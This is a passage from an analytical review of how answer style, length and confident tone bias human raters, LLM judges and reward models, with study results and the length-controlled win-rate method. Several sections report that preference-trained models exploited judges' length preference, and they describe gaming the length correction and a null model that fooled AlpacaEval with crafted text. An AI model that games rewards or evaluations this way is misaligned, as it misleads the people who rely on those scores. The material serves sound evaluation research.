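The raters were 377 crowd workers in the United States, who saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Another 20 raters, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They held master's degrees from English-speaking countries, but Wu and Aji did not select them for subject knowledge. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, which use the same 400-point scale as arena leaderboards.

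| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors 55 Elo points above the short correct ones, which implies a win rate of about 58% if a tie counts as half a win. The experts' ratings imply that the short correct answers would win about 69% of the time. Wu and Aji conclude that raters prefer answers with factual errors to answers that are short or ungrammatical. The crowd's ratings support this for short answers, but they put answers with major errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones. The experts were lenient about a single minor error, but rated ungrammatical answers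 216 points above those with major errors. The experts' ratings are less precise, since they made only 200 comparisons across 66 possible pairings, or about three per pairing.

The crowd's ratings suggest weak attention to errors more than a strong preference for style. The long correct answer had an implied win rate of only 59% against answers with major errors and 61% against answers with bad grammar. Agreement between crowd workers and experts was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

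Length is also an imperfect test of style, since a rater who chose the longer answer may have wanted completeness and missed the errors. The grammar comparison isolates style better, but GPT-4 wrote the learners' answers separately, so their advice differed as well as their English.

Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This barely helped crowd workers distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955, while the experts' ratings were 1040 and 787. Both groups rated long correct answers as more accurate than short correct ones, by 93 points for the crowd workers and 140 for the experts, although neither contained factual errors. Raters apparently treated length as a sign of accuracy, or let a good general impression of an answer influence their accuracy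 rating.

### Confidence and the errors people notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how assertive wording affects how well people find errors. The researchers had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language or to use complex language, and a baseline version had no such instruction. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 answers, another marked their errors, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error, or about 60 per version.

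| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowd workers marked was real, they found errors in only about 9% of the assertive answers that contained them, compared with 21% for the baseline answers and 57% for the cautious ones. They also missed more of the places where assertive answers misrepresented the user's request. The researchers checked few answers, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% in the rate of errors they found could easily be chance. It is harder to explain by chance the much larger gap between the errors they found in assertive answers and those the crowd marked.

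These raters were supposed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, so taking longer to check lowered their hourly pay. Median pay was above £13 an hour, which means a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Confident wording may have hidden mistakes they would otherwise have seen, or they may have checked little and guessed from the tone. The error counts would look much the same either way.

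Another test by Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters were partly guessing. The researchers occasionally showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different request. This made the answer irrelevant but didn't affect its accuracy, and they had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. A bad general impression seems to have made them suspect other kinds of errors.

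The manipulation changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Under the cautious instruction, one model responded to a question about making sloe gin with a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and a description of how to make ordinary gin instead. The same instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The figures in the table exclude refusals, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

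Complex language had little effect on the errors crowd workers reported. They marked factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones, while the researchers found them in 18.6% and 25.0%. If the difference the researchers found is real, complexity was a useful cue to accuracy that the raters hardly used. They do seem to have followed assertiveness, which was a misleading cue.

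Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. However, raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is likely to be persuasive because it is good. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a confident tone raised the quality ratings.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled the wording more tightly. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one picture and a short description of a social situation, then a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In other cases the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording, using words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average.

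Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. The effect of tone was statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for the type of error, confident wording lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with neutral wording. Tone had no significant effect on agreement with the verdict or on trust in the system, each measured on a seven-point scale.

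These percentages include responses to the sound reasoning, where 15.5% of participants reported an error that wasn't there. Part of the fall may therefore come from fewer false alarms, if confident wording made people less willing to report any problem. Park and colleagues found the largest effect for missing steps, which is some evidence that confidence hides errors that are hard to spot.

The study found no effect on agreement, but it was too imprecise to detect the small change that missed errors could cause. Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict 0.78 points more than those who reported one. Even if missing the error caused that whole gap, a drop of ten percentage points in the share of participants reporting an error would raise average agreement by only about 0.08 points. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.2 points either side of each average.

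The verdict influenced participants more than the tone did. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of participants reported an error in it if the verdict matched the situation's label in the source dataset, compared with 27% if the verdict contradicted the label. Participants apparently treated a conclusion they disliked as evidence of a bad argument.

Both of these experiments show that unwarranted confidence can discourage people from finding the errors that make it unwarranted. Stated certainty counts as substance by the editor's test, so the experiments don't show that a purely stylistic change, such as a new layout, would have the same effect.

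### A warmer version of the same answer

Warmth can be closer to pure style, because adding a greeting and some emojis need not change any claim. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot's first answer was correct for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants saw either neutral answers or the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", include emojis and end with a friendly offer of more help. They could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

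The warm version had no significant effect on whether people checked the answers or on how many questions they got right. Checking depended far more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere.

Warmth increased agreement with the chatbot when it was wrong by 0.72 in log-odds (p = 0.030), which roughly doubles the odds. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result and suggest that a warm tone subconsciously nudges uncertain users towards a wrong answer. But the estimate for correct answers was almost the same, at 0.66, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). For all answers combined, the estimate was 0.47 (p = 0.077). There is therefore no good reason to think, from these data, that warmth works differently on wrong answers.

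The effect, if real, is similar in size for right and wrong answers, which suggests that warmth may make a chatbot slightly more believable whatever it says, rather than hide its errors. The evidence is weak, however, because only one of these three tests reached significance. The sample may also be unusual, since many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the tracking extension.

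### When friendliness helps

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's tone affects success at a practical task. Participants had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map of an imaginary city. A friendly chatbot guided 155 of them and a curt, direct one guided 157. Another 158 received written directions instead. Both chatbots had the same route to describe.

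Users of the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the conversation, scoring it 101.9 on average on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the direct chatbot, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. They did not rate the friendly chatbot as significantly more helpful or natural. This is the best evidence among these experiments that people like a style for its own sake, but both chatbots scored about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, which left little room for a difference.

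The friendly chatbot's users also chose the right building more often (76%, compared with 62% for the direct chatbot's users), but tone may not be the reason. The friendly chatbot was instructed to repeat the directions patiently if a user became confused and to make sure that the user understood. The direct chatbot was instructed not to suggest any follow-up or clarification. Repeating directions helps someone who is lost, so the two chatbots differed in substance as well as style.

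People with written directions did best. The directions included every detail, such as which of several similar landmarks was the right one, while both chatbots gave such details only when someone asked. An evaluation that compared only the two chatbots would have correctly identified the better one but missed that written directions worked better than either.

Satisfaction was also a poor indicator of success. People who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who chose the wrong building, probably because the researchers never told anyone whether they were right. Frequent chatbot users tended to be more satisfied but less successful. Derner and colleagues suggest that these users may have relied on the chatbot too readily and checked the map too little.

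### When a rating should include style

Much of this "bias" may reflect a real benefit to the reader. A clear layout saves time, and a kind reply may encourage someone to keep going with a difficult task. None of these experiments varied headings, bold type or lists on their own, so we can't tell from them whether layout helps readers.

Hosking and colleagues told their quality raters to imagine using the chatbot and say how happy they would be with each answer. These ratings should include style, because they measure what users like, but they are a poor guide to accuracy when raters miss most of the errors. An overall rating is also suitable when other tests have shown that two answers are equally correct and complete, or when readers can judge the whole result themselves, as with a birthday poem.

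Style can raise a rating because raters like it or because they use it as a cue for quality. If readers simply like a friendly tone, the rating should include that benefit. When raters use style as a cue, the rating is only as reliable as the cue, and a company can train a model to produce the cue without the quality. Errors that raters miss make a rating wrong even by the raters' own standards. In the pasta example, a rater who preferred the attractive answer would probably change their mind after following its advice and eating undercooked pasta.

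An experiment could separate raters' informed style preferences from their misjudgments of accuracy by having them rate answers, showing them a verified list of each answer's errors, and then having them rate the answers again. Any style preference that remained among equally accurate answers would be one that informed readers hold. The change between the two ratings would show how much misleading cues or overlooked mistakes had affected the first.

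## How style affects judge models and reward models

Researchers know more about how style affects judge models than about how it affects people, because they can run a judge model on thousands of controlled pairs of answers. But the findings about judge models go out of date faster. The best-known ones concern models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and may not apply to the judge models of 2026.

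### What a judge is asked to do

A judging prompt usually contains the user's question, two answers, some criteria and a format for the verdict. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the prompt of Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test of 500 questions. The prompt tells the judge to write its own answer first, then look for mistakes in the two answers and consider whether they are helpful, relevant, concise and creative, and whether any information is missing. The judge must then pick one of five verdicts, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so evaluators often run each comparison in both orders.

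This prompt, like the one Zheng and colleagues used, gives the criteria no weights. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, use a simple model to estimate the weights that judges apply in practice. For each attribute k, such as correctness or verbosity, let dₖ be +1 if the judge thinks answer A has more of it, −1 if it thinks B has more, and 0 if it gives no stable opinion. Then

P(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …),

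where b is a constant and each weight w describes how strongly an attribute predicts the verdict.

In this model, style can influence a verdict directly, if the judge weighs an attribute such as verbosity, or indirectly, as when GPT-3.5 called a padded answer more accurate. Telling a judge to ignore length may remove only the direct influence.

### Five criteria and an overall verdict

Feuer and colleagues rewrote the Arena-Hard prompt so that the judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The new prompt defined each criterion and told the judge not to favour longer responses. Most of the tested models were fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and the rest were a few GPT models and a very small older model. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged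 over four judges from 2023 and 2024.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges implicitly favoured style and completeness. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they are calculated across models rather than individual answers. Almost any two good qualities will be correlated among models that range from 125 million parameters to GPT-4.

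A correlation of 0.999 also suggests that the judges weren't assessing style separately, and that their style scores may just have reflected their overall impressions. The prompt defined good style as varied and creative, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Yet one of the 8B models ranked above GPT-4 with answers that Feuer and colleagues describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite.

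In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues made the same kind of change to every answer from the top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again. Reversing or changing one salient fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

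The rewriting model had instructions to keep every factual claim, but extreme compression can remove explanations, which are part of an answer's substance. Most users would also dislike the sarcasm. Even so, a judge that scores mainly on substance should not penalize a terse answer almost five times as heavily as one with an important factual error.

### When the worse answer looks better

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, designed a test called LLMBar to find out whether judges fall for attractive answers that don't do what the user asked. It has 419 pairs of answers, and in each pair only one answer follows the instruction. Zeng and colleagues adapted 100 pairs from existing preference data and designed the other 319 to mislead. They made the largest group of misleading pairs as follows:

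1. They took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same dataset.
2. They had a weak model answer the original instruction.
3. They took the dataset's existing answer to the similar instruction, which came from a stronger model or a person.
4. They presented both as answers to the original instruction.

The second answer tends to be better written, but it answers the wrong question. For example, it might explain how to store rice when the user asked how to cook it. For the other groups, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction or an appealing but unhelpful answer, or the researchers wrote the pair by hand. They then showed most of the candidate pairs to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. Human experts agreed on the better answer in 94% of the final pairs.

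With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose the right answer in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon did worse than chance on the misleading pairs. ChatGPT did so partly because Zeng and colleagues had kept the pairs that fooled it. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often judges go wrong in ordinary use.

GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 80.8% when the prompt included rules such as prioritising honest execution of the instruction, and to 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and a reference answer before judging. GPT-4 could evidently already recognise some of the better answers, but had given too much weight to other qualities.

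### Polishing and padding

The two answers in an LLMBar pair differ in many ways at once, so a wrong verdict can't be traced to one feature of style. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controlled the differences more tightly. It used 2,092 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. For each question, GPT-4o produced a flawed version of a correct answer by introducing one error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim or a missing qualification.

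They then made two altered versions of each pair. In one, GPT-4o rewrote the answers in a more formal and authoritative tone, keeping the facts and roughly the same length. In the other, it padded only the wrong answer to about twice its length. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer in both the original and the altered pair.

| Judge | Original and polished | Original and padded |
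|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% |

Polishing the answers rarely made the judges miss an error. The judges might still prefer polished answers to plain ones, but this experiment couldn't detect that because both answers in a pair received the same treatment.

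The judges differed much more in how they responded to padding. GPT-4o changed its verdict on a third of the pairs when the wrong answer grew longer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on about 6%. All seven judges had the same prompt, so the difference comes from the models. The three most affected by padding date from 2024 and the other four from 2025. A serious preference for length in one generation of judges can therefore be small in the next, although seven models are too few to establish a general trend.

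Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least biased judge, was the most accurate overall but the worst at detecting missing qualifications. It chose the correct answer in 86% of those cases, compared with 95% for GPT-4o-mini. An answer that lacks a qualification is probably a little shorter than the correct one, so a judge that favors longer answers would tend to pick the correct one because of its length. The judges' rankings on padding and on missing qualifications had a correlation of −0.75, which fits this explanation.

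Other tricks can still mislead a judge that resists padding. Li and colleagues tested the judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct verdicts, and on JudgeBench-Pro, a related set with features added to bias judges. On knowledge questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy was 73.1% on JudgeBench and 29.7% on JudgeBench-Pro, well below chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 84.8% to 67.1%.

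The figures in the table also depend on which model inserted the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 inserted them instead of GPT-4o, the judges' accuracy on invented facts fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 22 points, so its 92.9% doesn't measure how reliable it is in general.

### Which attributes predict a verdict

Cao and colleagues studied a wider and more recent range of judges. They asked 21 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, for an overall verdict on each of 50,013 pairs of answers. Separately, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes. They asked each attribute question with the answers in both orders and used the reply only if it stayed the same. From these replies they fitted the weights in the formula above.

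Opinions about correctness predicted the verdicts much better than opinions about style. On a scale where the average attribute has an importance of 1, the correctness of the final answer scored 3.94 and the quality of the strategy 2.96. Verbosity scored 0.80 and formatting 0.41. Harmfulness was the most important attribute, at 5.37, and counted against an answer.

The weight given to each attribute varied between judges. When Cao and colleagues used the same attribute readings for every judge, formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral-Small-24B, while empathy had more weight than the correctness of the final answer for Gemma-3-27B.

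These weights are good evidence that most of the judges didn't choose answers mainly for their length or layout. Style may still have affected their choices indirectly, by influencing their opinions about which answer was more correct. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 92.5% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer. Judges, like human raters, may be using length as a cue to correctness. An experiment such as Li and colleagues' padding test captures both the direct and indirect effects, because it measures how changing the answer affects the verdict.

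### Very long answers

Most tests of judge models use answers of a few hundred tokens. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled six datasets whose answers average more than 9,000 tokens. The answers include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and fiction, and experts provided the reference judgements. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length and measured the accuracy of four recent judges, including Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.6.

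The relation between length and judges' accuracy differed across datasets. Accuracy generally fell as length increased for one set of research reports, for scientific surveys and for long chains of reasoning. For another set of research reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. Some judges were more accurate on longer pieces of creative writing, and accuracy on medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

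Chen and colleagues measured whether long answers are harder to judge, not whether judges prefer the longer of two answers. A judge with no preference for length could be less accurate on long reports because it has more text to check. The results are still evidence against length being a general cause of bad verdicts.

Length can still raise a judge model's score in individual cases. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of general software instructions, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

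### From preferences to training rewards

Preference training can pass a bias towards long answers or bold headings on to the language model. Whether the reward model learns to favour length depends on the data. Cao and colleagues checked how often the more verbose answer was the preferred one in several public datasets. It was preferred 79% of the time in Nectar, where the preferences come from AI, and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels come from benchmarks.

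In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues used three sets of preference data to compare answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Rewards rose much less when length was similar than they did overall, because most of the gain came from a shift towards longer answers. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training, as measured by a language model that simulated human preferences.

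Training for length was enough to produce most of the improvement in the score. The simulated rater may also have favored long answers, though, so the experiment doesn't show that this training made the answers equally good. Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned from their training data to favor longer answers. The experiment used small research models from 2023, so it doesn't establish how much of the reward comes from length in the systems that developers train in 2026.

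Feuer and colleagues later built SOS-Bench to measure what else changes when preference training raises a judge's score. It combines 19 existing tests with known answers, 152,380 questions in all, and reports separate results for knowledge (including mathematics, coding and reasoning), instruction following and safety. They tested three fine-tuned models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The judge score in the table is the Arena-Hard win rate against a fixed GPT-4 baseline.

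| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge scores rose by between 50% and almost 200%, while knowledge fell slightly in every case. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from chance, partly because only 740 questions tested it. Safety improved, with the Magpie model gaining five points. Someone who saw only the judge scores would have missed both the loss of knowledge and the gain in safety.

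Preference training may have made explanations clearer and advice more useful, which tests with known answers can't measure, so the table doesn't show that the rest of the improvement was style. Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models of the time. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes in Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.40 and 0.51 with HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. In this small sample, the judge was a better guide to what people liked than to how well models did on tests.

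Preference training often compares several answers from the same model, which are likely to be similar in substance. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that judges are much less consistent in such cases. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not keep stable preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult comparisons. Having judges write their own criteria first reduced this kind of inconsistency by 16.1%.

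Random inconsistency in a judge's scores adds noise to the reward, but much of it will average out over a long training run. A small but steady preference for longer answers won't average out, because it pushes the model in the same direction each time. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to compare two very different models and still train a model to write longer answers than the content needs.

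## Length-controlled win rates

If a judge model favours longer answers, an evaluator can try to estimate that preference and subtract it from the score. The best-known method is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues developed for AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 instructions from five earlier datasets. For each instruction, the judge gives the probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. In the standard set-up, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline.

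The length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's existing verdicts and use it to predict what the judge would prefer at equal length, without rewriting any answers.

### How the regression works

For an evaluated model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression assumes

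P(judge prefers m) = σ( [θ(m) − θ(b)] + φ · tanh(d/s) + [ψ(m) − ψ(b)] · γ(x) ).

The model term, θ(m) − θ(b), is m's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences across the instructions. The function tanh maps d/s to a value between −1 and 1, so extra length has diminishing returns. The value is 0.76 when m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer. The coefficient φ is therefore the most that length can add to the log-odds of winning.

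In the instruction term, γ(x) represents how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values let a model's chances of winning depend on that difficulty. For example, a model might lose to the baseline on most requests but do relatively well on coding. This term accounts for some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ(x) from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the remaining coefficients to each model's verdicts separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they drop the length term and average the predictions:

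length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( [θ(m) − θ(b)] + [ψ(m) − ψ(b)] · γ(x) ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.8, the answer is 1.5 standard deviations longer than the baseline's and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1.5) is about 0.905,

raw: σ(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.905) = σ(0.524) ≈ 63%

length-controlled: σ(−0.2) ≈ 45%.

The model wins most comparisons with its long answers but would lose most of them if its answers were the same length as the baseline's. If its answers were instead 1.5 standard deviations shorter than the baseline's, its raw win rate would be 28%, but its length-controlled win rate would still be 45%.

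The length-controlled win rate behaves like an ordinary win rate. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a win rate of 45% then becomes 55%. When a model is compared with itself, every difference is zero, so the win rate is σ(0) = 50%. Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by a function of length, generally lack these properties.

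### Verbose and truncated answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows three of the six models, with raw win rates before the slash and length-controlled win rates after it.

| Requested style | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9% / 41.9% | 13.7% / 23.0% | 9.2% / 18.2% |
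| No request | 50.0% / 50.0% | 18.3% / 23.7% | 15.7% / 25.3% |
| Detailed | 64.3% / 51.6% | 24.6% / 23.2% | 24.4% / 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw score varied by 41 points and its controlled score by only 10. Claude 2.1's controlled score still rose by two thirds between the concise and detailed versions. The correction may have left some length bias in place, or the detailed answers may have been more complete. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because any change in the score counts as a fault. For the same reason, Mixtral's steady score could mean that the correction removed a bias or that it hid a real improvement.

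The correction also reordered the leaderboard. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that lost the most places were open ones with preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

A developer could also try to exploit the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters and keeping the strong ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The short answers would lose and the full-length ones would win, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%.

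They added regularisation, a penalty that discourages large values of φ when the regression is fitted. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first, and to length only where the data strongly support it. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. Even without the penalty, the attack would have been a poor strategy, because every version of GPT-4 in the published results scored at least 30% with its answers intact.

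Length control offers little protection against other kinds of manipulation. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a "null model" returned the same specially crafted text for every instruction and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

### Agreement with human votes

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from votes in Chatbot Arena. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave p = 0.07, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

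*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, later reported a lower correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.908 across 20 leading models. The correlation was 0.913 for MT-Bench and 0.941 for LMSYS's own new test, Arena-Hard. Strong models are harder to rank than a mix of strong and weak ones, which probably explains part of the drop from 0.98.

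*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three versions of the Arena ranking, including one that adjusts the votes for answer length.

| Arena ranking | Correlation with raw AlpacaEval | Correlation with length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| August 2024 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.917 | 0.969 |

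With the August votes, which covered more models, length control improved the correlation with the ordinary Arena ranking by only 0.009 and with the adjusted ranking by 0.052. This pattern would arise if Arena voters somewhat favoured longer answers, because length control would then remove a preference that the ordinary ranking reflects. But two rankings that both correct for length should agree more closely whether or not either measures substance.

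Human preferences are an uncertain standard for this purpose. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that crowd workers chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority choice of crowd workers 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as an individual worker did (65.7%). The documentation also warns that these workers often favoured style over factual accuracy. They weren't Arena voters, but Dubois and colleagues call the Arena only a "silver standard", partly because its users may respond to surface features.

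The higher correlation is therefore good evidence that the corrected score predicts votes at least as well as the raw one. It isn't evidence that the corrected score tracks substance more closely, because any stylistic preference that voters and the judge share, such as a liking for bold headings, will also raise the correlation.

### When length carries information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mainly reward long answers for the information in them. If so, a correction for length also removes credit for useful content. They propose that

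quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer's content can't be predicted from the instruction.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea by varying GPT-4's answers and having GPT-4 Turbo judge them. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version's win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers with biased, illogical or toxic content also lost, even though their information mass was similar to the original's. Asking only for more detail raised both information mass and the win rate.

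These results show that a judge doesn't reward every kind of extra text, but they don't establish that length matters only because longer answers carry more information. An answer pasted three times is easy to notice, and in Li and colleagues' experiment with less obvious padding, GPT-4o changed its verdict on a third of the pairs. Entropy also doesn't separate true content from false, since an invented fact can be as unpredictable as a real one. The formula adds a probability of acceptance to an amount of information, and the two have no common unit, so it is best read as a qualitative claim.

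Hu and colleagues then replaced the regression with comparisons between answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and compared each test answer with a reference from the same range. Human raters judged the answers against both the standard AlpacaEval baseline and the length-matched references. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 with three different prompts.

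| Prompt | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, standard baseline | Judge, matched references | Humans, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled win rate is a prediction for answers of equal length, so human ratings against length-matched references are the better test of it. It is within two points of those ratings for the detailed answers and about six points too high for the concise ones. Hu and colleagues criticise the controlled figures for being up to 24 points away from the human ratings against the standard baseline, but that comparison is unfair because those raters saw answers of different lengths.

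For the last prompt, however, it is 9.5 points too low. Raters still preferred these answers at similar lengths, but the regression put them at about 50%. It may have removed some real quality along with the length. The two methods also measure slightly different things, since matching changes the length of the reference, while the regression estimates the effect of changing the length of the model's answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in matching, which is that writing to a word limit can alter the quality of the reference.

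They also used the matched references to study preference training, comparing Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation. This training lengthened the average answer from about 190 words to 275. Against the standard baseline, the judge's win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the 7B, 13B and 70B models. Against matched references, they rose by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Percentage points are hard to compare when win rates are this low, so log-odds give a fairer picture. In log-odds, between 53% and 67% of the gain remained. Length therefore explains a substantial part of the improvement, but the rest could come from tone, layout or better content.

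### Different questions, different lengths

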